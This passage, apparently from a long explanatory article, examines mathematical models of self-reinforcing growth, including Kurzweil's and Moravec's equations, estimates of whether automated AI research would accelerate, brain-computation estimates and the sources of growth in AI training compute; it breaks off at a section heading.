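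A smooth hyperbola also leaves out chance events. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the research funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of world output since 10,000 BC in which random shocks raise or lower growth, and early shocks affect everything later. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally, and in recent decades the economy grew more slowly than the model predicted. World output rose by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in recent years.

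All these long-run models, including the models of output, rely on ancient population figures, because economists estimate early output largely by assuming that most people lived near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that the figures are too poor to distinguish a steady acceleration from a few jumps. Published estimates range from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BC and from 170 to 400 million for AD 1, which implies that population doubled as often as every 1,200 years or as rarely as every 2,400. With the average that uncertain, nobody can measure how the growth rate changed within those ten thousand years. The reliable data begin shortly before the Industrial Revolution, so they contain one large acceleration followed by the recent slowdown.

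### When births stopped following income

In Kremer's model, more people produced more ideas, ideas raised production, and higher production supported more people. The first two steps still hold. There are far more researchers than in 1960, and world output per person has more than doubled since then. The third step no longer holds, because families had fewer children as they became richer. This, rather than a shortage of food or space, slowed population growth. Kremer had included this change in his model, where population growth first rises with income and then falls.

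No one could have predicted the change from the hyperbola, because it described the result of the loop without describing its parts. A forecaster in 1960 would have learned more from surveys of how many children people wanted than from another thousand years of population estimates. Moore had similarly anticipated the slowdown in chips by looking at the separate causes of their growth.

Hyperbolic growth could still return. If machines did research, investors could restore the feedback loop by spending income on more computers, regardless of how many children families had. Li, Gao and colleagues wrote in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026) that "hyperbolic growth is back all the same", now as a hypothesis about software. In the version they study, AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems.

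This loop could also run much faster than the old one. A child needs about 20 years to become a worker, while a company can build a data centre in a year or two and run a new model on existing chips as soon as the model is trained. Ideas would still become harder to find, but the chip figures suggest that the number of machine researchers could grow fast enough to compensate.

If some part of research still needed people, as in Jones's account of weak links, they would limit the loop because their number no longer rises with income. The loop also depends on continued spending on more machines. Investors can cancel a data centre within a year, much faster than the decades parents took to change how many children they had.

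## Mathematical models of self-reinforcing growth

In Kremer's theory of population and several other models, the present size of a quantity determines how fast it grows. Kurzweil wrote such a model for computing in his 2001 essay, and Moravec and others wrote their own. These computing models all describe the same loop, in which better computers speed up the work that produces better computers. Their results range from ordinary exponential growth to growth that reaches infinity within a few years, depending on the assumed strength and speed of the feedback.

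### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's model has two changing quantities. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per dollar, and W is "world knowledge" about how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and a and b are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow exponentially, which Kurzweil calls a "regular Moore's Law".

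To get a rising growth rate, he adds spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially at a rate s. Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing that the money buys, so dW/dt = bNV. If g is the growth rate of knowledge at the start, the equation becomes

dW/dt = g × e^(st) × W

and its solution is

W = W₀ × exp[(g/s) × (e^(st) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, because the growth rate, g × e^(st), itself rises exponentially. The essay, however, prints a different solution:

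V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this formula equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). Because the exponent contains t squared, the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, rather than by the same percentage as in a double exponential. If both curves double every four years at the start and every two years after 60 years, then after 120 years the double exponential doubles every 12 months and the t-squared curve every 16 months. After 180 years, the doubling times are 6 months and 12 months, respectively.

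Kurzweil solved the equation correctly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The earlier mistake did not affect his forecasts, because the curve he fitted to his 49 machines was a true double exponential.

A more serious problem is that the model makes the growth rate of computing proportional to spending, so a hundredfold rise in spending would cut a doubling time of two years to about a week. Spending on computers rose far more than a hundredfold after the 1940s, but the doubling time never fell nearly that far. The growth rate in Kurzweil's fitted curve rises by only 1.2 percent a year, which the model would match only if spending had grown just as slowly. His equations produce a curve of the right general shape, but they leave out the growing difficulty of research, which offset an 18-fold increase in chip makers' research effort.

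### Moravec's singularity

Kurzweil considered it cautious to make computing power merely proportional to knowledge, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, built this multiplication into the model. If one discovery halves the work a program needs, another gets twice the computing from the same number of circuits, and a third fits twice as many circuits into the same space, together they make computing eight times as powerful. Equal additions to knowledge then multiply computing power by equal factors:

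V = e^W

If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, W rises in a straight line and V rises exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, dW/dt = V = e^W. Dividing both sides by e^W and integrating gives e^(−W) = T − t, where T depends on the starting point. Therefore

V = 1/(T − t)

Moravec changed only one of Kurzweil's assumptions, the link between knowledge and computing power. With this change, growth is hyperbolic instead of exponential, and the model has a mathematical singularity at a finite time T, when computing power becomes infinite.

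He thought it more realistic that people would keep working at their old pace while computers gradually overtook them, which gives dW/dt = 1 + V. This model is almost indistinguishable from ordinary Moore's law for a long time, then quickly reaches a singularity. If human work alone doubles computing power every two years, the singularity comes 13 years after computers' contribution reaches 1 percent of people's, and two years after the two are equal.

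Moravec himself called V = e^W "surely too optimistic", since much new knowledge replaces older knowledge instead of multiplying its effect. But the model still produced a singularity when he weakened the assumption by replacing W in the exponent with its square root. It also did so with V = W², which describes a world where the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

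### The boundary between finite and infinite

Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec discussed these equations in 2003. Afterwards Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out what happens between V = W and V = W². He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, so that it approaches 1 as n increases. If W starts at 1, the equation dW/dt = W^((n+1)/n) has the solution

W = (n/(n − t))^n

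which is infinite at time n. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1, and an exponent of 1.1 gives one at time 10. As the exponent gets closer to 1, the singularity moves further into the future, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

Moravec also found an equation, dW/dt = W × (1 + ln W), whose solution grows faster than an exponential without ever becoming infinite. That solution is the double exponential exp(e^t − 1). Squaring the logarithmic factor restores the singularity.

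Kurzweil preferred the version with a single logarithm. In the 2005 appendix he justified it as a network effect, arguing that each of a network's n users gains a benefit proportional to ln n, so the network's total value is proportional to n × ln n. He also found infinite results implausible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord quotes his objection from the 2003 exchange: "It is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

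This objection does not favour the double exponential over the hyperbola. A finite world rules out endless exponential growth too, yet exponential curves have described computing well for decades. As Ord points out, a formula with a singularity can also fit a large part of a process that later levels off. Kurzweil's other reason, that past trends match a double exponential, has weakened since computing per dollar settled into a roughly constant doubling time.

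The mathematical boundary also matters less in practice than one might expect from the argument over it. In the following table, W starts at 1 and computers produce all new knowledge, so dW/dt = V.

| Assumed computing power | W at time 3 | W at time 5 | Infinite at time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = W | 20 | 148 | never |
| V = W^1.1 | 35 | 1,024 | 10 |
| V = W × (1 + ln W) | 190 million | about 10^64 | never |
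| V = W² | – | – | 1 |
| V = e^W | – | – | 0.37 |

The formula with the logarithm never reaches infinity, but at time 5 it already gives a value about 10^61 times as large as V = W^1.1 does. Any physical limit would have stopped both curves long before the singularity at time 10 mattered.

In all these models, the modeller's choice of how V depends on W determines the result. Nobody can use the historical record to establish which choice is right, because there is no unit for world knowledge. The models are therefore useful for working out what an assumption implies, but they are not independent evidence that growth will accelerate.

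### A threshold for AI research

Economists have since moved the question to quantities they can partly measure. They usually write

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of AI capability and k is a constant. The exponent r describes how strongly progress depends on the level already reached. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the effect when A starts at 1 and its initial growth rate, if it stayed constant, would double A every year.

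| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 7.5 | 20 |
| 1 | the same | 32 | 1,024 |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 70 | 135,000 (infinite at year 14.4) |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | infinite at year 2.9 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 times | infinite at year 1.4 | – |

The exponent has to combine the help from better AI with the growing difficulty of research. For this, researchers borrow an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

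dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ measures how much adding labour helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential whenever β is positive.

The result changes if AI systems do all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much human-level research a given amount of computing can do. The total research labour is then L = C × A, where C is the available computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

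dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and therefore r = 1 + λ − β. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research labour, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, while harder problems divide it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, even when the computing power stays fixed. In chip research β was only about a fifth of λ, judging by the number of researchers it took to keep density doubling.

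Ord points out that this models growth in the amount of labour rather than in intelligence. It assumes AI that can already do the research as well as a person, then calculates how many copies the same computers could run. He thinks it may understate progress, because the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But it could overstate progress if some problems require abilities that the system lacks, however many copies are running.

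### Estimates for AI software

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β without measuring λ or β separately. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. When this ratio is above 1, the feedback loop accelerates. Many papers also call the ratio r, although it is not the exponent r in dA/dt = kA^r, which also has its threshold at 1.

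Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast research effort had grown, measured by the number of human researchers in the field. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. They concluded that AI systems able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better successors within months, on the same hardware.

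The main weakness of this estimate is that it measures research effort by the number of researchers. AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and the amount available has grown fast too. If computing power drove much of the past progress, total research input grew faster than the number of researchers, and the true ratio is lower. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a fixed supply of computing power would slow automated research, as would the months it takes to train each new system. They argue that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training, and could keep doing so. That is plausible for a while, but using less computing power per experiment does not help if the important discoveries appear only in large experiments.

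A September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including Eth and Davidson, gives central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Li and colleagues, who use these figures in their own model, calculate the ratio of λ to β as 1.386. The exponent 1 + λ − β is almost the same, 1.39, because β is close to 1. At that exponent, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is eleven times as fast as at first. Infinitely many doublings would take 19 months. Chan and his co-authors treat that limit as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

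These central estimates are fragile. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but λ in Jones's equation is normally assumed to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and β at 1.01, the exponent would be 0.99 and the loop would not quite accelerate. However, both estimates come from the same data, so a lower λ would probably also mean a lower β.

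The working paper also reports an estimate of the ratio with a 90 percent interval from 0.727 to 2.094, which extends well below the threshold of 1. To illustrate this uncertainty, Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the interval, which gives a 74 percent chance that the ratio is above 1. Even if it is, there is a 15 percent chance that the model takes more than five years to reach its singularity, because a ratio only slightly above 1 produces very slow acceleration. The evidence therefore favours an accelerating loop but does not rule out a fading one.

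### Solomonoff's four years

The equations so far assume that every improvement immediately helps produce the next one. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had used a simpler example in which each round of improvement takes time. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) expected a general theory of machine problem solving within fifty years, and self-improving AI five to ten years after that.

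Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems then take over all the work of designing them. The next doubling takes two years. The AI designers now run twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. These are the same intervals as in the opening example of hyperbolic growth, so the speed of computers becomes infinite after four years. The example becomes unrealistic even before then. After ten doublings, with a day and a half left, designing, manufacturing and installing the next generation of computers would have to take only about 17 hours.

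Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to produce a new chip. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. The first four take 45 months in total, and computers then become 16 times as fast every year.

| End of year | Human designers | AI designers, no floor | AI designers, three-month floor |
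|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |
| 10 | 32 | – | 537 million |

The floor on doubling time removes the singularity, but after ten years computers are still about 17 million times as fast as they would have been with human designers. A longer floor would make growth much slower. If no doubling could take less than a year, computers would be 512 times as fast at the end of year 10 as at the start.

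Solomonoff's example also leaves out the wait for experiments and the growing research effort that each doubling requires.

### Generation time

Ord turns the floor in this example into a general condition. He defines the generation time as the time one full turn of the feedback loop takes, such as from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if two things are true:

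- The generation times shrink so fast that all of them, however many there are, add up to a finite total.
- The improvements, added together, have no upper limit.

The time per turn of the feedback loop can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity. Suppose turn n takes 2/n years, so the first four turns last 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and 6 months. Ten turns take 5.9 years, a thousand take 15 years and a million take 29. The total grows without limit, so only a finite number of turns fit before any date. If turn n takes 2/n² years instead, infinitely many turns fit into 3.3 years.

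Whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time depends more on how quickly improvements follow one another than on how large each one is. If an AI system's capability starts at 2 and is squared once a year, it passes four billion after five years and has more than 300 digits after ten, but it is finite on every date. If capability instead rises by just 1 at each turn, but the first turn lasts a year and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, the system completes infinitely many turns in two years and its capability becomes infinite.

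The equation dA/dt = kA^r does not show this difference because it has no generation time. It assumes that the feedback loop repeats infinitely many times in any interval, however short, so it always produces a singularity when r is above 1. If each cycle takes some minimum time, no value of r produces a singularity. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord considers this the default result of strong feedback, with a singularity as the special case.

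Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a model where improved software starts to help with research only after a fixed delay. With a three-month delay and the central estimates for AI software, the *number* of doublings completed so far eventually doubles about every six months, which is an enormous acceleration, but the total at any given time remains finite.

Shrinking doubling times are therefore not evidence of an approaching singularity. They can shrink because each turn of the loop brings a larger percentage gain, even if each turn takes just as long. In Ord's example, a capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If this pattern continued, capability would follow a curve with time squared in its exponent, the same kind of curve that appears by mistake in Kurzweil's essay.

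Real feedback loops have very different generation times. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology would take decades and finding a better way to train a model would take months, while an AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. The fast loops are probably the weakest, because a model that keeps improving its tools soon runs out of useful changes unless the model itself improves.

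He therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a rate set by human researchers. It accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, then becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, once the generation time cannot get any shorter. Finally, it levels off near some limit of hardware, algorithms or data. Solomonoff's example, with its three-month floor, goes through the same phases except the final levelling off.

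A technological singularity does not require infinite growth, so these results do little to weaken Vinge's or Kurzweil's forecast. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Infinity in the measure

Some quantities can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system makes errors on 10 percent of its tasks, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per error rises from 10 to 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinity after ten, when the system has simply become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord compares this to the apparent singularity at the edge of a black hole, which physicists eventually traced to their choice of coordinates.

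Whether growth counts as exponential can also depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Nobody has established which scale is right for intelligence, so a claim that AI capability is growing faster than exponentially means little without a stated measure.

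### How soon an observer could tell

If AI progress became self-reinforcing, it would at first look much like ordinary exponential growth. Li and colleagues calculated how long an observer would need to tell the two apart. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays constant under ordinary exponential growth, but in an intelligence explosion it shrinks a little after each improvement.

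The model assumes an ideally informed observer, who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both the original rate and exactly how fast the waits between improvements would shrink in an explosion. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of improvements, whether an explosion is under way, and accepts a 5 percent risk of error in either direction. The table gives the results for the central estimates of λ and β, assuming that an explosion is under way.

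| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer can recognise the explosion with most of the time still left if progress comes in many small steps, but only near the end if it comes in a few large ones. Small steps help because they are frequent and their effect on the waiting times accumulates. If the improvements are ten times smaller, the observer needs only about four and a half times as many of them, and they arrive roughly ten times as often.

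Large steps also make the date less predictable. If each improvement raises capability by 1 percent, the singularity falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start in 90 percent of cases. If each improvement doubles capability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. In relative terms, this uncertainty does not shrink as the date approaches, even for an observer who knows all the parameters.

Real observers would do worse than the table suggests, because they see only published papers and released models, not every useful idea, and they do not know the original rate. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that not knowing the rate would raise the number of improvements needed to detect acceleration by about 60 percent. If observers also do not know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is sure to be enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration would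 still look like steady growth. But the countdown in the last column assumes a loop with no delay. If each generation took some minimum time, there would be no final date, and observers would have longer to notice the acceleration.

Ord concludes that growth rates over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an approaching singularity, because whether one occurs depends on every later turn of the loop. He suggests that governments require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. A company can time its own training runs directly, while outsiders have to infer λ and β from noisy data.

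## From computing power to machine intelligence

The equations of self-reinforcing growth describe what happens once machines can do research. To predict when such machines would exist, Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how much computing a brain does, then projected the falling price of computing forward to find when an ordinary computer could match it. This method predicts when the hardware will be available, but most of the dispute has been about what else a machine would need.

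### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil multiplied three numbers. He took the brain to have 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations a second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Ray Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2023, and one cent to buy it in 2037. By 2049, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of ten billion brains.

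In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, a part of the brain whose job engineers had already imitated. He reasoned that the retina detects edges and movements at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second, which is 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure.

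The weak point in Moravec's estimate is the scaling factor of 100,000. He took the retina to be less than a centimetre square, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres. With that area and his thickness of half a millimetre, the brain is only about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and the estimate drops to about 3 × 10^12. Scaling by number of neurons instead of volume gives 10^12, since his figures are 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

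Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. The IBM computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second to do the same, or a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the comparison does little to confirm the estimate. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while examining about eight million positions a second on a desktop computer. Better software had cut the search needed for championship play by a factor of about 25.

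The most careful survey is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the research funder Open Philanthropy after talks with more than 30 experts. His main method is to count the signals crossing the brain's connections. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections, and its neurons fire on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross connections each second. If modelling the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 calculations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 calculations a second. Kurzweil's figure lies near the top of this range mainly because he assumed 200 calculations a second at every connection, including idle ones.

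Carlsmith also looked for an upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so Landauer's limit allows it to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every useful calculation erases at least one bit, the brain can do no more than that many calculations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 a second would be enough with the right software, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. These figures are all estimates of what would suffice, and a cleverly designed machine might need far less, just as Deep Fritz needed less than Deep Blue.

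### What an error costs in years

Defenders of these forecasts point out that exponential growth soon makes up for a bad estimate. Kurzweil wrote that an error of a factor of 100 amounted to about six years. A factor of 100 is 6.64 doublings, so he was assuming a doubling time of a little under a year. The next table gives the delay at other growth rates and the time needed to cross Carlsmith's whole range, a factor of 10,000.

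| Doubling time of computing per dollar | Factor of 100 | Factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 months (Kurzweil's formula for 2026) | 6 years | 12 years |
| 1.7 years (AI chips since 2016) | 11 years | 23 years |
| 2 years | 13 years | 27 years |
| 2.95 years (the fastest GPUs of their day) | 20 years | 39 years |

Uncertainty about the brain therefore matters much more at the rates engineers have achieved. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, a forecaster who accepted Carlsmith's range could not have narrowed the hardware date to less than a generation.

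By the lower estimates, that date has passed. Nvidia's $1,999 RTX 5090 graphics card, whose price-performance fell far behind Kurzweil's curve, does about 10^14 calculations a second at 32-bit precision and 1.7 × 10^15 at 4-bit. Moravec expected home computers to reach his estimate of 10^14 before 2030, and he was right. Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 is still 25 to 400 times what $1,000 buys, depending on precision. At 1.7 years per doubling, $1,000 would buy that much between about 2034 and 2041.

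Speed is only one requirement. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion connections stores about one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. He noted that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, so he expected enough speed and memory to arrive together. The graphics card has 32,000 megabytes, roughly a three-thousandth of his estimate for the brain. Carlsmith also warned that a processor sits idle if it cannot store its data or fetch it fast enough.

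### The software objection

In October 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the forecast in *Technology Review*. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but argued that faster computers only run existing programs faster, and that nobody could write a program with human intelligence without first understanding human thought. They expected progress toward that understanding to slow down because each discovery about the brain reveals more that needs explaining, an effect they called the "complexity brake".

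AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines three possible routes to the software for machine intelligence: scientists could understand the brain in detail, copy one from scans, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen considered all three unlikely by 2045. According to the outline, his claims about the pace of research have too little support, because without some measure of progress one cannot tell whether a slow field will reach a distant goal by a given date.

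Allen had also written that Kurzweil's laws were not physical laws and would "work until they don't". Kurzweil answered a week later, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints parts of both articles. Kurzweil compared his law to thermodynamics, in which a gas behaves very regularly even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. This comparison is too generous to his law. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and their irregularities cancel out almost perfectly. Setbacks at the handful of companies that make advanced chips are less likely to cancel out, because these companies copy one another's plans and meet the same physical obstacles at about the same time.

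Kurzweil's argument from the genome is better. Allen had stressed that each structure in the brain is unique. Specifying 100 trillion connections one by one, each leading to one of 100 billion neurons, would take several hundred trillion bytes. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, and Kurzweil thought that removing repetition would leave only tens of millions. The brain's initial design must therefore be highly repetitive, with experience supplying the rest, and machines can learn from experience too.

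This shows that the design is short, but a short design can be very hard to find. The rules of Go fit on a page, but it took programmers half a century to write a program that beat the best players. The genome also instructs cells that already contain the machinery for carrying out its instructions.

Kurzweil's second reply was that software also improves exponentially. In the debate published by Edge a decade earlier, he had cited speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By 2001, a far better one cost $50. Against Allen, he cited a report to the US president on a benchmark in linear programming, a method for planning production and transport. The benchmark would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold gain. Faster processors accounted for a factor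 of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. These are real advances, but on problems that people already knew how to state, and Allen's point was that nobody knew how to state the problem of general intelligence.

Allen has so far been more accurate than Kurzweil about neuroscience. Kurzweil expected good models of human intelligence, derived largely from the brain, by the mid-2020s. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning.

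### Which premises hardware can support

The philosopher David Chalmers examined the logic a year before this exchange, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His argument has three premises: there will be human-level AI before long, AI more intelligent than any human soon afterwards, and superintelligence, as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, soon after that. Each premise holds only if nothing such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it, and "before long" can mean centuries.

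One defence of the first premise is that engineers will eventually be able to simulate a whole brain. Hardware trends bear most directly on this argument, but they address only the computing power required, and someone must still scan the brain and model its parts. Chalmers thought that software was the larger obstacle, so extrapolating hardware trends was a poor way to predict when human-level AI would arrive. He would have been surprised to see it within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance by 2100.

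For the second premise he relied on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can improve to get a more intelligent result. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot refine the technique to produce a child who surpasses everyone. Copying a brain might have the same drawback. Running the copy on a faster computer would be useful, but a person who thinks a thousand times as fast is not obviously a better thinker. Good's intelligence explosion thus depends on how people make the first human-level machine, which cannot be predicted from charts of computing costs.

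### Software that comes from training

In 1998 Moravec pointed out that the computers running AI programs stayed at about one million instructions a second between 1960 and 1990, while the power of ordinary computers grew about 100,000-fold. Neither Allen nor Chalmers made much of this. Researchers had begun on the largest computers of the day and ended on $10,000 workstations, so shrinking budgets cancelled out the fall in prices. After 1990 the computing power available to each project began to double every year, and programs that read print, recognised speech and steered vehicles soon improved. Moravec concluded that AI had been held back for those thirty years by a lack of computing power more than by a failure of the field.

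He also saw that carefully handwritten programs did best on slow machines, while programs that learned from examples overtook them on faster ones. He expected large computers "at the factory" to process huge training sets and pass the results on to many cheaper machines. Companies now make and distribute language models in much the same way.

The strongest evidence for his view came from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin after less than a week of training on two graphics cards. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the pretraining loss of language models, their error in predicting unseen text, depends on the computation used to train them. The loss fell along a smooth curve as computation increased by a factor of more than ten million, so a laboratory could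 predict a large model's loss from the losses of small ones.

This answered Allen's objection in a way he had thought unlikely. Kurzweil had partly foreseen it. In 2001 he expected people to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language, and then to have computers read the world's literature. But he thought that copying the brain's design was the most compelling way to get the software. Developers did not copy a brain, and they did not have to understand human thought first. Their networks borrow little from neuroscience beyond the general idea of adjustable connections. Training turns computation and data into software that its makers could not have written, so hardware became relevant to the software problem itself. Training is also an extendible method in Chalmers's sense, because a developer can train a larger network on more data.

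It also made the old comparison with the brain much less useful for predicting dates, since training a system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10^10 calculations to label one picture and needed a billion times as many to train. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games against itself to master Go. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

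One could instead compare training with a human childhood and education. A brain that does 10^15 calculations a second performs about 10^24 in thirty years. Training Google's language model PaLM took more than that in 2022, but the model fell far short of a thirty-year-old's general ability. In a 2020 forecast, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used this lifetime figure as one of several possible estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI. Her estimate at the other extreme was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41, which is 17 powers of ten higher. She gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and two years later moved the date to 2040.

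### What made training runs grow

If training computation drives ability, Moore's law explains only part of the rise in ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.5 a year and that investment in hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together these multiply to about 11-fold annual growth in "effective compute", which the study rounds down to ten.

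Epoch AI's figures allow a finer breakdown of this growth. It estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and the length of notable runs by a factor of about 1.2. In its price data, the performance per dollar of AI chips grows by a factor of 1.49 a year. Taking 4.4 as the total, the remaining factor is 4.4 / (1.49 × 1.2) = 2.46, which mostly reflects larger purchases of hardware and agrees well with the DeepMind estimate. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which gives cheaper chips a share of ln 1.49 / ln 4.4, or 27 percent.

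| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth in computation | Share with algorithms and data included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.49 | 27% | 15% |
| Longer runs | 1.2 | 12% | 7% |
| More hardware per run | 2.46 | 61% | 35% |
| Better algorithms and data | 3 | – | 43% |

Cheaper chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in computation and about a seventh of the growth in effective compute. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as some newer estimates suggest, the share of growth in effective compute due to cheaper chips falls to 12 percent. Over ten years, cheaper chips alone would have multiplied training computation by 54, while growth of 4.4 times a year multiplies it by 2.7 million.

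This arithmetic understates the importance of the chips, because low prices were part of the reason companies bought so much hardware. At the price-performance of Nvidia's best AI chip of 2016, today's largest runs would cost about 37 times as much, and probably no one would have paid for them. The boom therefore depended on cheaper computing, even though most of the growth came from other sources.

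Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different pairings of the best public training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were nearly independent, so they multiply to a factor of 44, or about 1.9 a year. Data alone contributed a factor of 1.5 a year, as much as cheaper chips.

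Their models were tiny. The largest took 10^19 calculations to train, while OpenAI's GPT-4 took about two million times as many in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate. Small networks can store little and benefit most from carefully chosen text, so the advantage of better data may shrink at full scale. Patel and Han also think better designs mattered mainly because they kept training stable across many thousands of chips, making very large runs possible. That benefit doesn't show up when designs are compared at a fixed, small size.

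### How long the inputs can keep growing

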